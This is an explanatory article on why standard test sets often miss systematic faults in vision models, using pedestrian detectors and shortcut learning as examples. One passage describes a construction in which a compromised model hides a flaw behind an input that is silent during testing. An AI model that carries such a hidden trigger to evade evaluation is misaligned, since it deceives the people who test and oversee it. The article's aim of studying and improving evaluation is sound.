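# Can Standard Test Sets Detect Systematic Faults in Vision Models?

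## What a test set measures and what a systematic fault is

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a judgement about it. A classifier returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A detector returns a rectangle around each object it finds, such as a pedestrian or a car, along with a confidence score. To build a model, engineers collect images with correct labels and run a training procedure that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. A person cannot read the rule the model has learned from these numbers, so engineers judge the model by its results on images not used in training.

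Those results can look very good even when the model has a serious defect. A detector may find nearly every pedestrian in a city's test footage and still fail whenever a parked car hides a person's legs. Whether ordinary testing can reveal such a defect depends on whether the defect causes errors on the test images and on what the tester does with those images.

### Holding images back

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled street photographs. It shuffles them, trains a model on 8,000 and sets aside the other 2,000. Those 2,000 are the standard test set, and the model's average result on them is its test score. A score on the training images would mean little, because a model can do well on them by memorising them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA made this kind of scoring the norm in the late 1980s. Researchers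 had promised working machine vision since the 1960s, and the agency wanted a way to tell whether the work it funded was making progress.

Training and test images are usually said to come "from the same distribution", meaning the whole range of images that a source could produce and how often it produces each kind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the process that generates the data and the process that samples it must both be identical for the two sets. Shuffling the images before splitting them meets this condition. If one photograph in twenty shows a person behind a parked car, about one in twenty will in each set, and if no photograph does, neither set will contain an example.

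Practice is a little looser. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues built the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset from about ten hours of video shot from a car in and around Los Angeles. They split it by filming session, using six for training and five for testing. Pedestrians stayed in view for an average of five seconds, or about 150 frames, so splitting the frames at random would have put images of the same person, taken a thirtieth of a second apart, in both sets. The two sets still come from the same camera, car and metropolitan area, and in that sense share a source.

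What does the score on such a set estimate? For a model f and n test images with labels, Freiesleben and Zezulka define the empirical error as the plain average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where x is an image, y its correct label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average penalty over an endless supply of further images from the same distribution. The first number is a good estimate of the second under three conditions: the test images had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which somebody has to state and defend. "This model will make few errors on more images like these" follows from the score.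 "This model recognises pedestrians" does not.

### Accuracy, miss rate and AUC

Research on vision models often uses three test scores. Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly, so a model that labels nine out of ten X-rays correctly has an accuracy of 0.9. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare, as Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) warn radiologists in *ESR Essentials*. If five X-rays in a hundred show pneumonia, a model that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 0.95 but detects none of the pneumonia cases.

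The miss rate is the share of real objects that a detector fails to find. With TP for the objects found and FN for those missed, it equals FN / (TP + FN). A detector that finds eight of ten pedestrians has a miss rate of 2 / (8 + 2), or 20%. Under the common rule, an object counts as found if the area shared by the detector's rectangle and the one a human annotator drew is at least 0.5 of the area that the two cover together. If a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a rectangle of the right size but 10 pixels too far left shares 3,000 pixels out of 5,000, which gives 0.6 and a match. At 20 pixels too far left, the result is 2,000 out of 6,000, or about 0.33, and the tester records both a miss and a false alarm.

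The miss rate also depends on how confident a detection must be before it counts, so a miss rate reported without that threshold is nearly meaningless. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7% of pedestrians when every rectangle counted and 61% when only rectangles with a confidence of 0.75 or more counted.

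AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Google's online course page *Classification* gives 1.0 as the AUC for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. Suppose two patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The 0.9 is higher than all three healthy scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

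All three scores pool many cases into one number. None shows which cases went wrong or what in the image led to a right answer.

### When dependence on legs is undue

The running example is the pedestrian detector that depends on legs. Reliance is how much a model's output depends on a given cue or region of the image. Some reliance on legs is reasonable, since a pair of legs under the open door of a van is good evidence that somebody is standing there. Reliance is undue when both the cue may be missing or misleading in use and the rest of the image would have been enough for a correct output without it.

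Both hold for legs. Dollár and colleagues drew two rectangles for each partly hidden pedestrian, one around the whole body and one around the visible part, and averaged the results into a map of what gets hidden. The lower body was by far the most likely part to be hidden and the top the most likely to stay in view, since most things that stand in front of people in a street are low. Over 70% of the pedestrians were at least partly hidden in at least one frame. A human driver easily recognises someone from the chest up. *Filtered Channel Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) mapped where an earlier generation of detectors drew their information, and the head and upper torso ranked with the feet as the most informative areas.

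Cars have shipped with a limit of this kind. Volvo's *Collision warning*, an owner's guide to an automatic braking system, says the system "must have a full view of the person's entire body", including the legs, and cannot detect pedestrians who are partially hidden. The guide doesn't explain why, so undue reliance may not be the cause, but the person behind the parked car still goes undetected. Volvo's *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, written for a car that adds lidar and several other sensors, says that partial blocking can still prevent the car from identifying road users.

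A higher miss rate for people with hidden legs does not by itself prove undue reliance on legs, because any detector should do worse when less of the person is visible. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors on pedestrians from fully visible to 99% hidden and found that detection got worse as more of the body disappeared. To prove undue reliance, a tester has to show that hiding the legs reduces detection more than hiding a comparable part of the body does, or more than it should given what is still visible.

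*Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2026), a study of models that read emotion from body movement, distinguishes three meanings of reliance on a region. The region may be sufficient, so that a new model trained on it alone does well; hiding it may change the output; or the output may be sensitive to tiny changes in it. In that study, the torso did poorly as a sole input, yet the main model's output was more sensitive to small changes in the torso than in any other region. So the claim that the model relies on the torso was true in the third sense but unsupported in the first. For the leg detector, the second sense matters most, because a parked car hides the legs.

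### Errors the average dilutes, and errors that never occur

A systematic fault is a defect that makes a model fail repeatably under a condition that someone can describe. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, describe such faults using a "slice", a subset of the test data on which the error rate is significantly worse than the overall average. They add that a high error rate is not enough, because anyone could group all the images the model got wrong into a slice with a 100% error rate and learn nothing from it. The images in a slice must also share something other than failure, such as heavy occlusion or dark clothing. Suppose two detectors have the same miss rate of ten pedestrians in a hundred. If the people missed by the first have nothing in common, but those missed by the second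 were all standing behind parked cars, only the second detector has a systematic fault.

That fault at least causes errors in the test set. Anyone who looks can find them, but the average dilutes them because people behind cars are a minority. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical pedestrian model with a respectable overall score of 80% that does consistently badly on people with dark skin. A developer who saw only the overall score might well deploy the model.

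A different and nastier fault causes no errors in the test set at all, because the cue that the model uses always holds there. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture the star sat in the top right or bottom left, and the moon in the top left or bottom right. The test pictures came from the same source and had the same pattern, and the network did very well on them. But at least three rules solve that test set:

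- go by the shape, which is what the task's designers had in mind;
- count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars;
- go by position and ignore what the object looks like.

A model that follows any of the three rules gets the same answers right. More pictures from the same source would not separate them, since each new star would again have a star's shape, size and position. Geirhos and colleagues found out which rule the network had learned only by moving the objects. When the stars and moons were in the other corners, its performance fell to chance, so it had been using position. Pictures with randomised sizes would likewise have revealed a model that counted pixels. Such test images, from a source or condition that differs from the training data, are known as shifted data.

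Position in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but not everywhere the model will be used. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another, and the model's preference shows on samples where the two conflict. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran that sort of test with four shapes and four textures, where the correct label was the shape but the texture usually agreed with it. A small transformer network scored 1.000 on test images where texture and shape matched. When they indicated different classes, it scored 0.038, far below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, and it gave the texture's class in 94% of cases.

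Their experiment with photographs is even more worrying. They laid textures over pictures of ten kinds of object and fitted simple classifiers on top of existing vision models. When the texture agreed with the label no more often than chance during fitting, accuracy averaged 0.579 on test images whose texture matched the label and 0.569 on those whose texture conflicted with it. When the texture always agreed with the label during fitting, accuracy averaged 1.000 on matched images and 0.114 on conflicting ones. Anyone choosing by accuracy on matched images would have picked the classifiers that did much worse on conflicting ones.

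A real case occurred in pedestrian detection. Around 2008, researchers often tested detectors on small windows instead of whole photographs. The positives were cropped around a person, and the negatives were taken from uncropped scenes. Dollár and colleagues found that two published detectors had exploited effects at the window's edge, which distinguished positives from negatives even without a person in view. Both teams acknowledged the problem. One of the detectors, Shapelet, missed 85% of pedestrians in full images at one false alarm per image, and the corrected version missed 50%.

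The test set determines which of the two kinds a fault belongs to as much as the model does. The INRIA dataset, the most widely used pedestrian dataset when the Caltech one appeared, mostly shows people who are fully visible and large in the image. A detector that recognizes people only when their legs are visible would make few errors there because of hidden legs, and it would make no such errors on a set where everyone's legs were visible. On the Caltech footage, the same detector would miss hundreds of people.

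### Three uses of the same images

A team with 2,000 test images can use them in three ways, including to compute a score. Whether a standard test set detects systematic faults has a different answer for each use.

The first is the single average, which needs only the labels. A fault like the leg detector's makes the average slightly worse without indicating the cause, and a fault like the star-and-moon network's does not change it.

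The second is a breakdown, which reports the same results separately for each subgroup of test images that share a stated attribute. This requires extra labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had annotations marking 17 points on each body as visible or hidden, and found that detectors performed worst when the lower body was out of view. A breakdown can reveal errors that have little effect on the average, if someone has labelled the right attribute and the subgroup has enough images. It cannot help with the stars and moons, because the test set contains no stars in the top left, the subgroup that would expose the network's fault.

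The third use is to make altered copies. The tester blanks out the legs of a pedestrian whom the detector found, or moves a star to another corner, and runs the model again. This can expose reliance on a cue that never fails in the original images, because the alteration creates an exception. However, the altered copies no longer belong to the distribution that the test set came from. If the tester covers a pedestrian's legs with a grey rectangle, the output may change because of the rectangle and not because the legs are missing.

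## What probability theory says a test score can show

### A guarantee about the average

If unaltered test images are independent draws from one source, a model's score on them comes with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds for any model, however complicated or poorly understood.

The guarantee is Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Take n independent test images and a penalty between 0 and 1 for each. As before, R̂(f) is the average penalty on the test set, and R(f) is the expected error. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the inequality in the form that matters here:

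$$P\big(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The left side is the probability that the test score is off by more than t. For 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05. Then 2nt² = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, and

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}\approx\frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, the margin t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a model gets 5% of them wrong, its error rate on further images from the same source lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A range calculated this way misses the true rate for at most one test set in twenty. With 2,000 images the margin is 3 points, and halving it takes four times as many images.

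The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of images the source could produce, so 10,000 images give the same margin for a large city as for a village. The margin is conservative because the formula has to hold for every possible error rate. For error rates near 5%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of only about 0.4 points.

Video frames don't meet the condition that the images are independent, because neighbouring frames are so alike. For this reason, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, count only one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven when they estimate how much test driving an automated car would need. A typical pedestrian in the Caltech dataset appears in about 150 frames. If a detector's result were the same in all of them, 10,000 pedestrian frames would amount to only 67 independent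 cases, and the margin would be 17 points.

The model also has to be fixed before anyone sees the test results. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the danger with a cartoon in which scientists test so many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne that one eventually appears to have it. A team that compares 1,000 models can still get a guarantee that covers all of them if they were all fixed beforehand. The 2 in the inequality becomes 2,000, and the margin on 10,000 images grows to 2.3 points. But if the team keeps adjusting a model in response to its test score, the inequality no longer applies as it stands.

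### How a small subgroup disappears in the average

Suppose a test set has 10,000 independent pedestrians, and 200 of them (2%) have hidden legs. Two detectors each miss 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. Detector A misses 10% of the hidden-leg cases, or 20 people. Detector B misses 45% of them, or 90 people. The totals are 510 and 580, so the overall miss rates are 5.1% and 5.8%.

B is more than four times as likely as A to miss someone behind a parked car, but their test scores differ by only 0.7 percentage points. If two detectors differ only on a subgroup that makes up a share q of the cases, and their miss rates on it differ by d, their average miss rates differ by qd, here 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. That is half of the Hoeffding margin on either score. A sharper statistical test could just about show that B is worse than A, but not where the extra misses come from. A detector that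 misses 5.8% of pedestrians whether or not their legs are hidden would get the same score as B, even on a test set of ten billion pedestrians.

The 200 hidden-leg cases taken alone settle the matter. The margin for 200 cases is 9.6 points, which puts A's miss rate on them between 0.4% and 19.6% and B's between 35.4% and 54.6%. The ranges are far apart. They don't stay apart when the test set or the subgroup shrinks:

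| Pedestrians | Share with hidden legs | Overall miss rates, A and B | Margin on the overall rate | Expected hidden-leg misses, A and B | Margin on the hidden-leg rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% (200 people) | 5.1% and 5.8% | 1.4 points | 20 and 90 | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2% (20 people) | 5.1% and 5.8% | 4.3 points | 2 and 9 | 30 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1% (10 people) | 5.01% and 5.04% | 1.4 points | 1 and 4.5 | 43 points |

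If one detector misses two of 20 people whose legs are hidden and another misses nine, that is only weak evidence that the detectors differ in how well they find such people. A detector that misses a quarter of such people on average would miss two or fewer out of 20 about 9% of the time, and nine or more about 4% of the time. With only ten cases, the evidence would be weaker still.

The Hoeffding ranges of A and B separate when the margin falls below half the gap between their scores. When 2% of pedestrians have hidden legs, half the gap in the average score is 0.35 points, and detecting it takes about 150,000 pedestrians. Half the gap in the hidden-leg subgroup is 17.5 points, which takes 61 hidden-leg cases, or about 3,000 pedestrians in total. For a subgroup of 0.1%, the average requires 60 million pedestrians and the subgroup score about 60,000. The number of pedestrians needed grows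 with 1/q² for the average but only with 1/q for the subgroup score, where q is the subgroup's share of pedestrians. Breaking down scores by subgroup therefore requires far fewer pedestrians, though a rare condition still calls for a very large test set or a deliberate search for more cases.

Testing many attributes also creates a multiple-comparisons problem. A team that checks 100 attributes, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about five to look like faults even if the model has none.

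### When no failures turn up

A detector that missed nobody in a tested subgroup may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, the "rule of three". With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and state it for samples larger than 30. By this rule, a detector that finds all of 200 people with hidden legs may still miss up to 1.5% of such people. If it finds all of ten, it may miss up to 26% by the exact formula.

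The rule applies to conditions as well as errors. If none of 10,000 test pedestrians uses a wheelchair, wheelchair users make up less than 0.03% of the pedestrians that the source produces, but they may be far more common where the car will drive.

For rare and serious failures, the amount of test data needed becomes impractically large. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that an average human driver in Germany causes at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, it would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without causing one. They also ask for a car safer than a human driver and assign only part of the permitted risk to the vision system. In the best case, that system's test set would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost more than a trillion euros, compared with Germany's 2019 economic output of 3.5 trillion.

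None of this makes a clean result worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift a tester's beliefs. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. After n trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

If p is 1%, 138 clean trials halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. A single failure in 520 trials would still count in the model's favour, since about five would be expected at the higher rate. If p is 0.1%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds by 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Kaur's examples are sets of harmful prompts for language models, but the same arithmetic applies to images of pedestrians. Kaur sensibly concludes that a test of a given size can certify some claims and not others, and that a team can work out which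 before running the test.

### Two cues that always go together

More images would help in all of these cases, but not in the case of the stars and moons. If two models give the same output on every image that the source can produce, every term in the average penalty is the same for both, so their scores are equal no matter how many images the test set contains. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even a tester who knew everything about the source could not tell which of the two models they had.

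Consider a pedestrian detector reduced to two cues, a visible head and visible legs. In the source, every window with a pedestrian shows both and every window without one shows neither. Four simple rules fit:

| What the window shows | Does the source produce it? | Head rule | Legs rule | Both-cues rule | Either-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and legs | Yes | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
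| Neither | Yes | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Head only | Never | Pedestrian | Nobody | Nobody | Pedestrian |
| Legs only | Never | Nobody | Pedestrian | Nobody | Pedestrian |

All four rules score 100% on any test set from this source, but two of them miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. A breakdown cannot help here, just as it could not with the stars and moons. The number of rules that fit also grows very fast as cues are added. Three cues that always go together have eight possible combinations, and the source produces only two of them. A rule can give either answer on each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules get perfect scores.

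Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that a sound model and a compromised one can match exactly on every measure that a tester can compute from source images, their labels and the model's outputs on them. They add to the input a number v that is always zero in the source. The sound model ignores v, and the compromised model is identical except that it adds W times v to its internal score. That product is zero on the source, so both models have the same accuracy and AUC there. Once some inputs have v = 1, the compromised model's accuracy can fall below the sound model's by any chosen amount under 50 points. They liken v to a sensor channel that is silent in normal conditions, and say their construction proves that such pairs exist, not that models in use usually contain such a flaw.

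They also prove a version in which v varies slightly in the source. The two models' scores then differ a little, and the difference shrinks to zero as v approaches a constant. This connects the identification problem to dilution, because for any test set of realistic size, a rare enough exception is practically equivalent to no exception.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the flaw requires access to the model's internals. That is right under the theorem's assumptions, but those limit the tester to inputs from the source. A tester who can give the model an input with v = 1 doesn't need access to its internals. In the two-cue example, a single picture of a head without legs is enough to tell the head rule from the legs rule, and masking the legs is a practical way to make one.

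What if the exception does occur in testing, but is much more common in use? Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in its test data and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test inputs with snow, δ the share in use, Δ the difference that snow makes to the average penalty, and m the number of test inputs. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the error in use from those inputs alone has, in the worst case, an average error of at least

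$$\frac{\delta\Delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose snow appears in one test image in 10,000 but in every image the model processes in use, and raises its error rate by 50 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, the estimated error rate in use can be off by 11 points or more on average. With 100,000, this lower bound falls to almost zero because the test set will contain about ten snowy images. But if snow can never appear in the test set, the bound stays at 12.5 points regardless of the number of test images.

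Images from the source also cannot show which rule is the right one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars in cities. A model can label these by the object or by the background. People want it to use the object because they know what the labels are for. That doesn't always mean using shape, since colour may be the better guide for traffic signs. Teney and colleagues conclude that scores on same-source data cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere without an added assumption. This problem can arise in practice, because retraining a single network can produce models that differ in this way.

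A team that adds a second program to flag images unlike the source still has to assume something about the images the model will be given. *GradPCA* (2025) presents a program of this sort and includes a theorem showing that for every such program there is some kind of unfamiliar image on which it does no better than guessing.

### How much reliance a perfect score allows

The four rules have the same score but use the legs to different degrees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a measure of this called model reliance. Let X₁ be the feature of interest, X₂ everything else in the input and Y the label. The original loss is the expected penalty on ordinary examples. The switched loss is the expected penalty after X₁ has given way to X₁′, the value of the same feature in another, independently drawn example:

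$$e_{\text{orig}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(X_1,X_2),Y\big),\qquad e_{\text{switch}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(X_1',X_2),Y\big).$$

The switch keeps the feature's usual range of values but breaks its connection with the label. Fisher and colleagues mainly use the ratio of switched to original loss, where 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles. They also give a difference version, e_switch − e_orig, which suits the two-cue example better because the original loss there is zero and the ratio is undefined.

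If half of the windows contain a pedestrian and the legs are switched, the new legs are present in half of the windows with each label.

- The legs rule is now wrong in half of all windows, so its reliance on legs is 0.5.
- The head rule is unaffected, and its reliance is 0.
- The both-cues rule misses half of the pedestrians and raises no false alarms. That is an error in a quarter of all windows, and a reliance of 0.25.
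- The either-cue rule misses nobody but raises a false alarm in half of the empty windows, which also gives 0.25.

The last two results show a weakness in the measure. Both rules rely on legs to the same degree, but only the both-cues rule misses the person behind the parked car. A tester who cares about missed pedestrians should count misses and false alarms separately after the switch.

By symmetry, reliance on the head is 0 for the legs rule, 0.5 for the head rule and 0.25 for the other two. Each rule's reliance on the legs and on the head adds up to 0.5, so a rule that relies more on one cue relies less on the other. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, describe this pattern as typical of highly correlated features, where one may matter only in models in which the other does not. Measuring a single good model would not reveal this pattern.

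For that reason Fisher and colleagues look at all good models together. They fix a reference model and a tolerance ε (unrelated to Srivastava's ε), and collect every model of a given type whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within that collection. If the lowest value is high, every good model must depend on the feature, and if the highest is low, none does. In the two-cue example with ε = 0, reliance on legs ranges from 0, where a model ignores them, to 0.5, where it guesses at chance without them. A model with a perfect score could fall anywhere in that range.

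A few exceptions in the source change this. If 2% of pedestrians have a visible head but hidden legs, the legs rule and the both-cues rule miss them and so err on 1% of all windows. With ε = 0, both rules drop out of the collection, and the highest reliance on legs falls to 0.245, the value for the either-cue rule. With ε = 0.01, both rules return, and the highest value is 0.49. The exceptions therefore help only a tester who can detect a difference of one percentage point in the error rate. This is easy if there are no other errors, since a tester would see about 100 errors in 10,000 windows instead of none. But a real detector makes other mistakes too, and a one-point difference is then within the Hoeffding margin.

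The switch works by creating examples outside the source. It pairs one window's head with another's legs, and some of these combinations never occurred. Fisher and colleagues worry that some could not occur at all, and they offer a conditional version that switches X₁ only between examples with the same X₂. In the original two-cue example, every window with a head also has legs, so this conditional switch changes nothing and all four rules show zero reliance. A tester who uses only combinations found in the source therefore still faces the identification problem.

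These definitions are harder to apply to photographs than to a table of numbers, because legs are a patch of pixels and not a column that one can shuffle. Fisher and colleagues worked out ways to compute model class reliance for linear models and some related types, but left it as an open problem for neural networks.

### Whether the test images are a fair sample

The discussion so far has assumed that the test images are drawn at random from the population of interest. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that in most areas of computer vision they are not. That population is all the images a model could be given in use, and nobody can list them and pick at random. Dataset builders choose some categories and gather pictures for each from search engines or with their own cameras. This resembles quota sampling, which survey researchers learned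 to distrust. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

Their mathematics comes from survey theory. Let N be the size of the population, n the size of the test set, σ² the variance of the model's correctness across the population, and ρ the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the model's getting it right. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

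$$\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]\times\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2.$$

If the correlation ρ is unknown, the best general limit on the mean squared error is about σ², which can be as large as 1/4. This limit is useless because it allows a typical error of 50 points and doesn't improve with more images. Goldman and Tsotsos assume a seemingly small correlation of 0.1 and find that a test set containing half the population would be only as accurate as a random sample of 100 images. They infer that getting within 5 points requires at least half of all possible images.

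That inference does not hold. By the paper's own formula, ρ² cannot exceed n/(N − n) when the test set is less than half the population. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, this caps ρ at about 0.000003, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible. Nor is "half the population" a general requirement.

A test set can still understate a model's error rate if the way its images are collected favours those the model gets right. Suppose a model errs on 10% of the images it meets in use, and the collectors are twice as likely to include an image it gets right as one it gets wrong, perhaps because they favour daylight and people in full view. The test set will then show an error rate of 0.1 / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9), or 5.3%. With ten thousand images the margin around that figure is 1.4 points, and with a billion it is almost zero. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it bounds the distance from the error rate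 under the collection procedure, which here is 5.3%, rather than from the 10% rate in use.

How much a biased test sample matters depends on what the score is for. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a page introducing a book on the subject, describes ranking models on a shared test set as a driver of the field's progress. A ranking can still be correct if the bias raises all the models' scores by about the same amount. But those inflated scores would not support a claim that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand. Goldman and Tsotsos are concerned with claims of this kind, about failure rates in safety-critical use.

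They accept that real random samples work, and give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, that collection serves as a random sample of future X-rays. Extending the result to nearby hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays are similar.

A random sample of the images in use would also largely solve the identification problem. Any condition that matters in use would appear in the test set about as often as in reality, so a fault that causes errors in use would also cause them in the test. But the average would still dilute those errors. In an example from Goldman and Tsotsos, a model with an error rate of 1%, well below the permitted 5%, is wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population.

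## Models with the same test score that behave differently

The head rule and the legs rule get the same test score because somebody designed the example that way, but ordinary training also produces models with tied scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. When those models behave differently on other data, an engineer can't use the test score to choose the better one.

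Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days, so early case numbers grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.2, the early data fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them.

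A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two. Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as people want it done.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

A neural network's internal numbers start at random values, and training usually goes through the images in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Training again with a different seed produces a different model from the same images, design and settings.

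D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on another huge image collection, which differed only in the random choices made during their final training on ImageNet. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover. One, ImageNet-C, corrupts the ordinary test images, for instance by blurring them. Another, ObjectNet, has new photographs of some of the same kinds of object in varied settings and positions.

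| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

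On ordinary images the 50 ResNets are practically interchangeable. On pixelated ones their accuracies vary more than 20 times as much, and if they follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 should be about 11 points apart. Ordinary accuracy was little help in predicting which copies would cope. Better models do tend to improve on both kinds of test, but among copies from one recipe the correlations between ordinary and corrupted accuracy were weak, with confidence intervals that all included zero. (Fifty copies are too few to rule out a modest correlation.)

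Only the spread in accuracy between copies of a model is evidence of underspecification; the average drop is a separate finding. Motion blur lowered the accuracy of every ResNet from about 76% to about 10%, but the drop was similar across copies.

D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two copies gave different labels to the same image. For ResNet-50 the share was 16.0% on all of ImageNet, 24.5% on the ImageNet categories that also occur in ObjectNet, and 50.9% on ObjectNet itself. Most of this rise is to be expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree. Disagreement was 0.66 times the error rate on all of ImageNet and 0.69 times on ObjectNet. The spread in the copies' accuracies is better evidence that they behave differently on ObjectNet. If their errors there had fallen at random, a spread this wide would have been very unlikely (p = 0.002). On ordinary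 ImageNet the spread was consistent with random errors (p = 0.203).

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and split the test images into halves. The copies that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so retraining until a copy scores high selects one that was lucky on those particular images.

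The seed does change which images a copy gets wrong. One test picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the copies and another by 60.7%. Both were right in 21.8% of copies, close to the 22.0% expected if the two results were unrelated. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives an approximate variance for the test error across copies,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{R})\approx\frac{R}{2n},$$

where R is the average error rate and n the number of test images. The formula assumes that the copies' votes are calibrated, so that of the images that 30% of copies call "cat", 30% really are cats. With an error rate of 5% and 2,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.35 points, even if all the copies are equally good.

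Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracies would differ with unlimited test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary images and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, a set whose images differ markedly from the training photographs. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' main claim. However, the differences on sketches are still small in absolute terms, and Jordan could not explain them.

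### Retinas, skin and later replications

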